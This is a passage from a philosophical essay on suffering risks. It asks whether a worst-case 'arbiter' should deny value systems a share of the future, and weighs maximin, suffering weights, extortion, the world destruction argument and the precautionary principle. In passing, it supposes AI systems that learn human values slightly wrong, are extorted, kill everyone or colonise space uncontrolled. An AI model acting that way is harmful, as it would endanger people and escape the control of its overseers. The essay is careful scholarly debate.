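Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than missing by a wide margin. An AI that gets human values slightly wrong might still have learned not to let anyone be eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason not to simulate such deaths if it found that useful. The risk from near misses alone is close to zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and it disappears if someone succeeds perfectly. It is highest somewhere in between, and Tomasik doesn't say which side of the peak we are on.

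People who never hand their values to an AI face a milder version of the problem. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, and this has created a trade in animals to set free. Hunters trap birds, keep them in appalling conditions, sell them for release and then try to catch them again. This trade exists only because people care about birds. Still, Tomasik assumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering today than it causes. He also thinks human psychology rules out the worst errors, since it is hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as is physically possible. A share in human hands is therefore much more likely to end in a harmful but well-meant mistake than in complete inversion.

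### Compassion gives threateners a target

Even if the arbiter's goals are never inverted, other people can exploit them by threatening to cause the suffering the arbiter most wants to prevent. The victims would be beings with no part in the quarrel. Baumann suggests in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threats against an AI that has learned human preferences might involve whatever violates those preferences most effectively, such as killing people.

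Yudkowsky sees the same danger in an AI that fully understands human values. Such an AI would also know what people would most hate, and if anyone can extort it, the most effective threat is to bring about that outcome. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, strategic threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering".

Resources make this worse because there is no point in extorting someone who has nothing to hand over. Giving a suffering-focused person a galaxy creates a motive to threaten them, and the more heavily they weight suffering, the less believable the threat has to be. Suppose an arbiter with a suffering weight of 10,000,000 can hand over a share worth +1 or risk a disaster worth −1 before weighting. Considered as a single decision, handing over the share is better whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in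 10,000,000, a threshold that almost anyone capable of space travel could meet.

A reputation for never giving in to threats would remove much of the incentive to make them. But someone may test it, and then the arbiter has to either let the threatener carry out the threat or give in and lose the reputation.

People discussing s-risks online have disagreed about whether civilisations that hate suffering would increase or reduce it overall. Some argue that anyone who creates suffering on a vast scale would most likely do so because others hate it so much. If so, another civilisation that hates suffering could increase the total, and people who want to prevent suffering could make it worse by gaining resources. Others think it just as plausible that such civilisations would reduce suffering by using their influence against it and bargaining with those who would cause it. An intermediate guess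 is that experienced civilisations reduce suffering on balance, while immature ones create much of the temptation to make threats and have almost no power to do good.

Nobody has evidence that could settle whether one's own value system passes the test, so a suffering-focused arbiter can't assume that giving more power to people who agree with them will reduce suffering. This worry applies less to humanists, who have many other things to lose.

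### The arbiter could simply be wrong

The arbiter could cause a disaster through a factual mistake, even without a faulty machine or an enemy. An arbiter who wrongly believed that computers cannot suffer might use a share to run billions of programs that suffer, perhaps to work out how to prevent suffering elsewhere.

People can also share a concern and disagree completely about what it requires. In another of Tomasik's examples, Anthony wants people to protect animals and the environment, and he persuades Briana to care deeply about suffering. Briana notices how much wild animals suffer, concludes that there should be less wilderness, and campaigns to reduce animals' habitats. Anthony is horrified. By his standards, it would have been better if she had spent her time on something unrelated.

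Mistakes about probability matter most for exactly the kind of tiny figure that makes the suffering-focused view look safe. Suppose the arbiter is 99.9% confident in the estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, and thinks that if it is wrong, the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01,

or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. The same doubt about the art collectors' 10 in a million raises their figure to about 20 in a million. The suffering-focused view started out ten times safer than they were and is now less than twice as safe. The humanists' figure of 1 in 1,000 hardly changes. To justify a claim of one in a million, the arbiter would need to be far more certain than people usually are about anything this complicated.

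The arbiter might also be wrong about ethics, or about whether the future is good or bad overall. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus argues that we seem to be significantly or even completely ignorant about the net value of the long-term future. People who work on s-risks take such uncertainty seriously. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* warns against premature action because increasing s-risks "could be the worst thing we ever do", and advises readers to watch for ways a desire for status distorts their altruism. DiGiovanni suggests that targeted efforts might be better than broad ones, which can backfire by influencing many things unintentionally. Excluding almost everyone from the future would be an extremely broad effort, so it would carry this risk.

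### Who guards the empty galaxies?

Enforcing the exclusion also takes power. The humanists and the utilitarians will not stay out of a galaxy just because the arbiter has refused them, so someone must be strong enough to keep them out. Whoever does that commands vast resources, so step 1 of the argument applies to them as well.

Suppose a single guard keeps all five shares empty, and all five end in disaster if the guard goes wrong. If the arbiter had granted the shares instead, the expected number of disasters would have been about 0.1, nearly all of it from retributive order. The guard does better if the chance of going wrong is below about 1 in 50. But the arbiter could have refused only retributive order. The other four value systems have an expected total of only about 0.001 disasters, so a guard who keeps those four shares empty does better only if the chance of going wrong is below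 about 1 in 3,600, which is hard to believe of anyone with unchallenged power over several galaxies.

Putting one guard in charge also makes the worst outcome more likely. If the five value systems fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10¹⁹. If the guard has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of going wrong, total disaster is ten trillion times as likely. Real failures would not be independent, since one war could ruin several shares, but dividing power would still give some protection against a single mistake. Someone who worries mainly about the worst case should be especially reluctant to give up that protection.

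People who want to exclude everyone else for the good of the world also share that aim with some fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the most ardent fanatics as utterly convinced that they have found the one infallible authority. It treats fanaticism as a matter of degree and says a mild form is arguably part of human nature, since everyone is somewhat prone to overconfidence and to favouring their own group. One commenter on the essay argues that the values of whoever holds power matter most, and that superintelligent AI could make the imbalance of power almost infinite.

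Another commenter objects that danger can come from confident, systematic worldviews whose supporters see them as universal and benevolent, as well as from fanatics. The commenter's example is the mass killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence while speaking of freedom. The objection could also apply to a suffering-focused arbiter who feels that the danger comes only from other people, because a moral theory that puts preventing suffering above everything else is certainly systematic and well-intentioned.

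### Can the arbiter claim an exemption?

An arbiter could defend a suffering-focused share of the future by pointing to future safeguards, but the same safeguards would protect a humanist share, so it would be unfair to count on them for one applicant and not the others. Yudkowsky notes that nobody worries about how close a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is to one that gets −34; engineers just prevent the error. He thinks a system should be kept further than this from outcomes worse than death, and there are proposals for doing so. Other proposals would divert threats towards something harmless, though Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that these can run into problems when the two sides don't know how attractive different threats are.

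A better defence is that concern for suffering motivates the people who study these dangers. In his essay, for example, Tomasik carefully argues that his own values might backfire. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* includes promoting concern for suffering among its most promising aims, despite its warnings about acting too soon. This is a good reason to want such people around and to listen to them, but a much weaker reason to give them a galaxy, because their research needs little more than time and salaries.

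The arbiter could also reply that if every value system fails the test, we learn little about any one of them from its failure, just as we learn little about a candidate who fails an exam that nobody could pass. This reply is reasonable, but it applies to the humanists as much as to the arbiter, so the arbiter can no longer use the test to exclude them.

An exemption is special pleading if no reason for it would apply equally to others in the same position. Suffering-focused people do have one real advantage in that they don't need to create any minds, which removes the risk of misconfiguring creatures meant to be happy and reduces the need for digital workers. But they are also more exposed to threats, and Tomasik's calculation leaves little room for improvement. The arbiter might still conclude that they are safer than humanists. Someone judging their own side should probably ask an outsider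 to check.

But "safer" is a claim about probabilities, so an arbiter who uses maximin or vetoes all risk cannot claim the exemption. An arbiter who accepts some risk can claim it honestly by stating how much is acceptable before looking at who meets that limit, so that the humanists can try to meet it too.

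## Which value systems survive, and is an empty future safe?

If an arbiter sets a limit in advance, some value systems may meet it. Four kinds look promising because each almost completely rules out at least one way astronomical suffering could arise.

### Four candidates for survival

People whose goals don't involve minds, such as the art collectors, don't want to punish anyone and wouldn't try to create happy creatures, which they might design badly. If a fault inverted their goals, they would destroy sculptures. Even threats against them would be fairly harmless, because they would be aimed at the collection.

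The robots that build the sculptures might still suffer. The collectors would also be well placed to threaten others, because torturing people would only use up materials and wouldn't trouble their consciences. Admitting only the collectors would mean giving up love, knowledge and everything else that requires a conscious being. An arbiter who thinks only experiences matter would get nothing in return for the remaining risk of suffering.

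Other people would be content with one planet. Their community would not fill a galaxy with workers and would have little that anyone could extort. But a disaster on one planet could still be astronomical if it lasted long enough. Pettigrew's long miserable future has only ten billion people alive at a time, but it lasts a billion years. The bigger problem is that people on one planet cannot stop others from taking the remaining galaxies, so their modesty protects the future only if nobody else tries to take them. If only such people were allowed into the future, they would lose almost nothing by their own standards, but everyone else would lose nearly all the good that those galaxies could hold.

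A view that values only happiness is safe from inversion, as Tomasik's joke about positive utilitarianism implied, and nobody can extort its holders by threatening to cause suffering. But it does nothing to prevent suffering as a by-product. Ajantaival (2022) describes a vast population in nearly perfect bliss whose bliss would become perfect if a smaller population lived in hell. Suppose 10³⁵ minds enjoy 99% of the greatest possible bliss, and tormenting 10²⁵ others would provide the last 1%. The gain equals 10³³ fully blissful lives. If a life in hell is as bad as a fully blissful life is good, anyone with a suffering weight below 100 million would accept the trade. Someone who counts only happiness would accept it however many victims there were, so this view is an odd choice for an arbiter who wants to prevent suffering.

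That leaves people who want nobody new to exist. They would create no digital workers, no violent games and no badly designed paradise. But like anyone who cares a great deal about suffering, they could still be threatened with it, and their goals could still be inverted. Letting only them shape the future would also mean giving up every happy life the resources could support.

It also matters how far pessimists would go. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp suggests that a consistent pessimist might want to develop "berserker probes", machines that would eliminate life involving severe suffering on other planets and make it less likely to evolve again. Crisp adds in a footnote that developing them would increase the risk of astronomical suffering, because it would involve advanced AI. Wanting an empty future can therefore lead to an extremely ambitious programme for the whole universe.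 If pessimists stay at home instead, admitting them has the same result as leaving the galaxy empty, which is the last candidate.

### The world destruction argument

Philosophers have discussed emptying the world since the 1950s, mostly as an objection to *negative utilitarianism*. On this theory, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the example of a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore requires the ruler to use it, which Smart thinks would plainly be wicked.

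Popper also had two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to allow no tyranny. A "benevolent world-exploder" seems to violate both. But Smart thinks these principles matter because of what happens without them. In his view, tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer that misery after the explosion.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the argument to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory. Philosophers still discuss it, as in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026). Some change negative utilitarianism to escape the argument. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires the end of all sentient life.

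Knutsson responds that the objection works at least as well against the theories its supporters prefer. Suppose somebody could kill everyone and replace them with beings who had a slightly higher surplus of happiness over suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the existing world were a paradise with no suffering. Negative utilitarianism would forbid some of these replacements, because the new population might suffer more as well as enjoy more.

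Much depends on which kind of killing seems worse. Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent something terrible is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Killing to make room for happier beings is harder to excuse. Utilitarians might answer that a good person would develop a character that rules out mass killing, whatever the calculation. But their theory would still count the killing as right if it had the best results, and negative utilitarians can give the same answer.

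This is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian. It won't persuade anyone who thinks that killing everybody is wrong on any theory, and it gives the arbiter a second value system whose holders might end the world. A test for suffering alone wouldn't detect the danger from either system, since painless killing leaves nobody to suffer. An empty future is "safe" in step 3 only in the sense that it contains no suffering.

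The arbiter's refusal kills nobody, unlike the ruler's weapon. Ajantaival argues that people who judge acts purely by their results should ignore this difference and ask, as with Omelas, whether they would create the world in question. Ajantaival defends *minimalist* views, on which only reducing bad things makes an outcome better. On such a view, a world of endless bliss with one small involuntary pain is worse than no world at all.

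That sounds absurd, but Ajantaival points out that rival views have a similar problem. If only pleasure and pain count, adding a single pinprick to a rich and varied world whose pleasures and pains exactly balance makes that world worse than nothing. The comparison is fair but limited, because a perfectly balanced world would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas a minimalist would reject any world with a pinprick in it.

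### Why suffering-focused authors don't try to empty the world

Ajantaival accepts the conclusion in theory but not in practice. Minimalists have no reason to prefer an empty world to one without troubles, and far more people would help them bring about the latter. They also have a lot to gain from cooperation, because almost everybody else wants to avoid a terrible future too, and to someone focused on suffering, the difference between a terrible future and a decent one is much larger than the difference between a decent future and none.

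Trying to empty the world would probably fail. According to Knutsson, a nuclear war seems unlikely to kill everyone, and pathogens or self-replicating nanorobots that could do so would be extremely difficult to develop. Advanced AI looks like the most feasible method, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to fill space with far more sentient beings, and so cause more suffering than it ended on Earth.

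Extinction might not end suffering permanently either. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering. If all sentient life died, it might evolve again, and a new species might eventually colonise space. Ajantaival also considers a civilisation capable of permanently ending all life on Earth. If it had that much power and cared that much about suffering, it could probably do more good by surviving and preventing suffering elsewhere.

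The idea of a planet completely free of suffering may be misleadingly appealing. Ajantaival cites a study in which people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920, although most agreed on reflection that saving 230 was better. Removing all suffering from one planet is a complete success on a small scale, which could distract people from what happens on billions of others.

Knutsson mentions a further reason against killing everyone, which comes from decision theory. Someone who kills everyone for their own values gains some evidence that similar people elsewhere will act just as ruthlessly for theirs. A large enough universe may contain a great many such people, and the killer might hate what they do. This argument is speculative and depends on a disputed view about how to make decisions. A simpler reason is that violence makes other people more violent. Ajantaival recommends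 that minimalists treat nonviolence as practically absolute, because weaker norms against aggression make s-risks more likely.

These replies are strong, but most of them depend on facts about the world. If the button were perfectly reliable and pressing it affected no one elsewhere, Ajantaival's view would still favour ending any world that contained suffering. The replies also rely on estimates of what is likely, so an arbiter who follows maximin cannot use them.

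### Humanity could prevent suffering as well as cause it

Vinding and Baumann, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, suggest ordering humanity's possible futures by their effect on total suffering, from those in which humanity causes a vast amount to those in which it prevents a vast amount. They think discussions of s-risks usually consider only one of these two extremes, or tails.

Vinding and Baumann offer a simple model in which *N* civilisations cause a total amount of suffering *S*. If we know nothing special about humanity, we can treat it as a random one of the *N*, so its expected contribution is *S*/*N*. We can't infer much about the range of possibilities from this average. A typical person adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some campaigners reduce it and a few sadists increase it a great deal. Civilisations may vary just as much. Vinding and Baumann don't think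 we should assume that ours is much better or worse than average, because nobody knows what an average civilisation is like.

The two tails can require opposite policies. Reducing the risk of human extinction helps if humans would otherwise leave space to a crueller civilisation, but may do harm if humans are the cruel ones. Better values and more cooperation help in both cases.

### Who would take an unused share?

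How much of the universe would stay empty without us depends on how common other civilisations are. Vinding and Baumann quote estimates by Lukas Finnveden that imply very little of it would stay empty.

| Part of the universe that humanity could reach | Fraction | What happens if humanity stays at home |
|---|---:|---|
| Others have colonised it by the time humanity arrives | 95% | Others keep it |
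| Free when humanity arrives, but others would come later | 3.5% | Others take it |
| Free when humanity arrives, and nobody else would come | 1.5% | It stays empty |

Of the 5% that humanity could claim, others would eventually reach about 70% and the remaining 30% would stay empty.

These figures assume that humanity leaves the galaxy and depend on the *self-indication assumption*, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in one's position exist. Suppose a crowded universe would contain a thousand times as many civilisations like ours as a sparse one, and the two otherwise seem equally likely. The assumption then makes the crowded universe a thousand times more probable. But if civilisations were extremely common, one of them would probably have reached us by now. Together, these considerations suggest that the universe is about as crowded as it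 can be without our having noticed.

Many people reject this way of reasoning. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) find a large probability of little or no alien life. The number of civilisations depends on several factors that nobody knows well, and the three researchers think that only overconfidence about those factors leads people to expect to see aliens. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* models the spread of civilisations under several rival assumptions. The 95% therefore depends on a disputed principle, and treating it as a measurement would be a mistake.

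Still, the figures matter for step 3 if they are even roughly right. If the arbiter refuses a share that would be unoccupied when its new owners arrived, there is a 70% chance that somebody else will come. If those newcomers have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster as the humanists, the refused share carries a risk of 7 in 10,000. The utilitarians, the art collectors and the suffering-focused view are safer than that, so even an arbiter who cared only about minimising the chance of disaster would admit them. The humanists, at 10 in 10,000, would narrowly fail, but they would pass if the newcomers' chance of disaster were above about 1.4 in 1,000.

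An arbiter with a suffering weight of 2,000 faces a similar choice. Granting the humanists a share is worth about −1. Refusing it is worth about −0.7, because newcomers just like the humanists will probably do the same things with it. Refusal is still better, but it avoids less than a third of the expected harm. It becomes the worse option if the newcomers' chance of disaster is above about 1.2 in 1,000. Nobody can estimate the dangers of an unknown alien civilisation anywhere near that precisely. (A maximin arbiter gets the tie described earlier.)

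Even proof that we are alone in the universe would not make it safe to choose an empty future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if humans died out, another animal species might build a civilisation, or an uncontrolled human-made AI might colonise space. The universe might also already contain suffering that future people could relieve. They therefore think people who focus on suffering have considerably more reason to value human survival than it first appears.

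If somebody will colonise almost everything anyway, the quality of the colonisers matters more than their species. Vinding and Baumann think classical utilitarians could accept this too. Unless classical utilitarians have some reason to expect human colonisation to go better than average, they would do better to improve it than to insist that it happen.

### Is human survival good in expectation?

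For distant galaxies, an arbiter who refuses every share makes much the same choice as someone who prefers human extinction. Mogensen (2023) describes a wide range of opinion about extinction in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, while the philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

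Mogensen also distinguishes human extinction from an empty world. An engineered pandemic could kill every human but would probably spare most other animals, because pathogens do not spread easily between distantly related species. Someone who would welcome human extinction because of how people treat animals is therefore not asking for an empty world. People who want humanity to survive also have different reasons. Some care about the number of flourishing lives there could be, which is a reason to want humanity to settle other galaxies. Others think humanity is worth conserving, as a language or an old building might be, and one inhabited planet might be enough for them.

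Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend human survival on consequentialist grounds. As a rough check, they modelled a civilisation like today's spreading through space with its farmed and wild animals. The result is positive if they weight each individual's welfare by its number of neurons, because happy people dominate, but negative if they use the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then count for much more. With the square root, one person counts as much as about 5 cows, instead of 28. A technical choice that few people have an opinion about can therefore decide whether the future is good or bad.

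They put more trust in their argument that future agents will probably not value what we would hate. They also think that work to prevent extinction tends to promote peace and coordination. They conclude that such work is positive in expectation on most consequentialist views, though its value ranges from neutral to extremely high.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give little weight to the possibility that humanity could survive for now and decide later whether to colonise space. They argue that the worst futures are mostly ones in which indifferent or malicious agents are in control, and that those agents would make a worse decision than we would.

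DiGiovanni argues in a critique of their essay that the result is not robust. If happiness and suffering simply add up, then for any world full of flourishing people, a world with a huge population in agony counts as better as long as it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Giving suffering moderate extra weight doesn't avoid this conclusion, because a weight of 1,000 only multiplies the number of barely good lives needed by a thousand. DiGiovanni thinks many people might, on reflection, give some kinds of suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness could outweigh them. The future could then be bad even if most people in it were happy.

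DiGiovanni is also less optimistic about moral progress. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been wrong, because factory farming greatly increased it. But DiGiovanni opposes trying to bring about extinction, and thinks people on both sides should work on making the future better.

Crisp considers a more extreme position, the pessimist view that it would be good overall if an asteroid destroyed all sentient life on Earth and made it impossible for such life to evolve again. Crisp argues that this view is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, but doesn't claim that it is true. The argument relies on an hour of torture by electric shock, which pessimists think no amount of good could counterbalance. It barely depends on small probabilities, because a long future on Earth will almost certainly contain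 many such hours.

The claim that no amount of happiness could make up for an hour of torture faces two difficulties. First, tiny steps lead from an hour with a sore hangnail to an hour of torture, so at some point a slight increase in intensity would have to turn a pain that enough happiness could make up for into one that nothing could. Crisp answers that we can tell that a completely smooth head is bald without knowing how many hairs a person must lose to become bald. Second, the hour could be spread across an enormously long and happy life as 3,600 separate seconds, and choosing death to avoid them looks like a mistake. Crisp replies that we may be underestimating how bad those seconds are, or that an hour of torture includes dread and despair, which need time to develop. The point about dread is more convincing, but it makes the pessimist's case depend on prolonged ordeals and not on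 the intensity of pain alone.

Crisp concedes that the absence of any sign of alien civilisations counts to some extent against pessimism. If pessimism is correct and advanced civilisations tend to discover the truth about ethics, one of them should have destroyed us by now. The more civilisations there are, the more surprising our survival would be. A universe with many civilisations would be harder to empty, and our survival in it would be some evidence that an empty future isn't the best one.

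## Does the result refute the method?

The worst-case argument excludes almost everyone, and an empty future may not be safe either. Many people will conclude that the reasoning is flawed. This objection is a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which the critic assumes the premises, derives a conclusion that nobody should believe, and infers that at least one premise is false.

### What a reductio needs

For a reductio to work, people must have more reason to reject the conclusion than to accept all the premises. The critic must also show which premise is mistaken. The worst-case argument has three premises: (1) every value system carries some risk, (2) a decision-maker should judge by the worst case or weight suffering very heavily, and (3) refusing a value system a share of the future is safe. Only premise 2 describes a method, so if the mistake is in premise 3, the method may be fine.

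Someone who rejects the conclusion can still have some confidence in step 2 if they doubt step 3. Suppose they are 95% sure that excluding nearly everyone is wrong. The three steps together imply that nearly everyone should be excluded, so this person can be at most 5% confident that all three are true. But if they are 99% sure of step 1 and only 50% sure of step 3, they can be up to 56% confident in step 2 (the 5%, plus the 1% chance that step 1 is false and the 50% chance that step 3 is false).

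A critic who wants to blame the method can stipulate that refused galaxies will certainly stay empty forever. Step 3 is then true, and anyone who is still 95% sure that exclusion is wrong can be at most 6% confident in step 2. But some people will no longer be sure. Those who see no value in creating happy people may think it reasonable to leave such a galaxy empty. To persuade them, the critic needs an example that looks wrong by their standards.

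### Four charges against four rules

Critics can object that a worst-case rule treats a torturer and a humanitarian alike, forbids every option, condemns its own user, or lets a negligible chance outweigh everything else. These are separate objections, and no rule is equally vulnerable to all of them.

| Charge | Maximin | Veto on any risk | Minimising the probability of disaster | Finite suffering weight |
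|---|---|---|---|---|
| A torturer and a humanitarian fare alike | Yes, if their worst cases are equally bad | Yes | No | No |
| Every option is forbidden | No | Yes, unless some option is perfectly safe | No | No |
| The user fails the test | If an unused share is perfectly safe | Yes | If an unused share is less risky | If the weight is too high |
| A negligible chance outweighs everything else | Yes, if the alternative is perfectly safe | Yes | Yes | Only if the weight or the disaster is large enough |

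Maximin never forbids every option when there is a worst outcome to compare. If all the options tie, maximin permits too much, because the arbiter may choose any of them, including the torturer.

The charge about the torturer and the humanitarian is the most likely to persuade people who care only about suffering. Suppose the arbiter has to give a galaxy to one of them. The torturer will almost certainly cause a disaster, but has a small chance of a change of heart. The humanitarian will almost certainly do well, but might lose control in the same unlikely circumstances.

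| Who gets the galaxy | Usual circumstances (999 in 1,000) | Unlikely circumstances (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Torturer | −1 | +1 |
| Humanitarian | +1 | −1 |

The example is contrived, but it leaves probability as the only difference between the options. Maximin ranks them equally because the worst outcome is −1 either way. Leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst states, also ranks them equally. Yet someone who wants only to prevent suffering has an overwhelming reason to choose the humanitarian, so the objection to maximin doesn't depend on valuing happiness.

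A veto does no better, because it forbids both choices. An arbiter who minimises the probability of disaster, or who uses a finite weight, would choose the humanitarian.

### Harsanyi's two jobs

The closest precedent for the charge about negligible chances is a dispute over social justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what institutions people would choose if they did not know their wealth, talents or place in society. Rawls thought they would follow maximin, and so judge a society by how well its worst-off members live. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi replied that nobody should follow maximin even in everyday life.

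Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is for a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is for an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that starts so soon that the New Yorker would have to fly there.

| Choice | The plane crashes | The plane does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | A poor job, but alive | A poor job, but alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | An excellent job, and alive |

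Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the poor job in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job in Chicago. Expected value weighs the better job against the risk of dying. If the Chicago job is worth 10 units more than the New York job, and dying is 10,000 units worse than the New York job, flying makes sense whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 1,000. Harsanyi objects to maximin because no rational person lets a possible misfortune decide everything regardless of how unlikely it is.

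Refusing a share is like taking the job in New York, so the objection carries over to the arbiter. But Harsanyi also assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon for any other reason, which plays the same part as step 3. If the New Yorker might be hit by a taxi, both jobs could end in death, and maximin no longer gives a reason to choose New York. Harsanyi's claim that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street likewise holds only if staying indoors is perfectly safe. In real life, maximin may more often fail to favor any option than favor one that is too cautious.

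Two other differences make caution more reasonable for the arbiter. The New Yorker risks only their own life, for their own benefit, whereas the victims of a ruined galaxy would not be the people who benefited from a successful one. Airlines also have accident records from which to estimate the risk, and no such records exist for galaxies. These are good reasons to demand more safety from the humanists than from an airline, but they don't justify ignoring the difference between a 1 in 10 chance of disaster and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

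A defender might say that such chances are too uncertain to use. Harsanyi answers that people reveal their probabilities through their choices, whether they want to or not. For example, someone who chooses to receive $100 if a candidate wins an election, rather than $100 if the candidate loses, is acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning.

The arbiter's refusals reveal probabilities too. If success is worth *G* and a disaster is as bad as *S*, expected value favours refusing a share only when the chance of disaster is above

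*G* / (*G* + *S*).

When *G* and *S* are equal, refusing is justified only if the chance of disaster is above one half. When *G* is 1,000 times *S*, the chance has to be above 99.9%. A maximin arbiter refuses in both cases, and would still refuse however large *G* became. The arbiter acts like someone who is almost certain of disaster, and Harsanyi can see no justification for that much pessimism.

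### Can maximin work in special cases?

Rawls warned against relying too much on counterexamples, because he thought every theory is probably wrong somewhere and what matters is which one is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi agreed that a counterexample to a minor detail proves little, but he aimed his own at the central principle of Rawls's theory. He also accepted that maximin and utilitarianism usually lead to similar choices, so he thought the comparison should focus on cases where they disagree.

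In another of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two people with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls later replied that maximin is a principle for the basic structure of a society and was never meant for small decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answered that a whole country faces the same choice when it allocates medical care among hundreds of thousands of patients. If moral principles change above some number of people, he wanted to know what the number is and why.

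A more careful defence limits maximin to certain kinds of decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who builds on conditions that Rawls suggested. Maximin applies only if

- the decision-maker has little or no reliable information about probabilities;
- the decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
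- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes are realistic.

An arbiter could plausibly claim that most of these conditions hold, since nobody has reliable probabilities for value systems, astronomical suffering is unacceptable, and some routes to it are realistic. But the condition about gains fails for humanists, who care enormously about how much better the future could be than an empty galaxy.

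The result does hold for someone who thinks only suffering counts. But if an unused share carries no risk, this person doesn't need maximin, because they would already refuse on expected value. This fits Harsanyi's suspicion that maximin is sensible only where it roughly agrees with expected value.

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon applies maximin to a much larger problem. If people take precautions against a climate catastrophe, the worst case is that they spend money preventing something that was never going to happen. If they do nothing, the worst case is that survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. McKinnon argues that justice to future generations requires the precautions, even if nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. Her argument is much easier to accept than the arbiter's because being wrong would only waste money, while an arbiter who needlessly refuses the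 humanists wastes everything that a galaxy of people could have enjoyed.

Some writers prefer *minimax regret*, which takes such losses into account. For each possible state of the world, it compares what a choice achieves with the best that any choice could have achieved. The decision-maker then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If a success is worth 1,000 and a disaster −1, refusing the humanists a share could fall short by 1,000 and granting it by only 1, so the arbiter grants it. But the torturer would get a share too if the stakes were the same, because minimax regret still ignores how likely each outcome is.

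### When precaution forbids everything

The charge of forbidding every option has a precedent in arguments about the *precautionary principle*, which roughly means "better safe than sorry". Governments have used versions of it in environmental law since the 1970s. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, does not object to weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

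Strong versions of the precautionary principle require much more. Sunstein cites a declaration from a European conference on the seas under which even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is sufficiently serious. The arbiter's veto applies almost exactly the same rule to value systems.

The philosopher Neil Manson divides precautionary principles into three parts, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) summarise in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* as a damage condition (what harm might occur), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be that it could) and a remedy. In what Manson calls the *catastrophe principle*, the harm is catastrophic and the mere possibility of it is enough evidence. The worst-case argument has the same structure, with exclusion as its remedy.

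Manson's objection comes from a problem with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they might lose infinitely much by not believing. Critics replied that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution against a catastrophe might itself lead to one, so if the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the precaution.

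Sunstein argues that this happens constantly with real regulations. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the United States considered stricter limits on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some water companies and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein calls these *substitute risks*. Regulations can also delay benefits. Years of extra testing protect patients from dangerous drugs but may let others die waiting for good ones. Sunstein concludes that the strong principle leads "in no direction at all".

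Only half of this carries over to the arbiter. Patients who die waiting for a drug suffer the harm that the principle is supposed to prevent, but the happy people who might have lived in a galaxy do not suffer if it stays empty. A veto on astronomical suffering therefore gives no weight to lost benefits, unless the refused applicants would have relieved suffering somewhere else.

Refusing a value system its share still leaves the risk of what others would do in its place. Newcomers might take the empty galaxy and ruin it, and so might whoever guards it. The veto therefore forbids granting the share, refusing it and guarding the galaxy.

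The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out replies to Sunstein from defenders of precaution. Alan Randall says the charge of paralysis assumes both that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. But most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and history suggests that the two risks are often very unequal.

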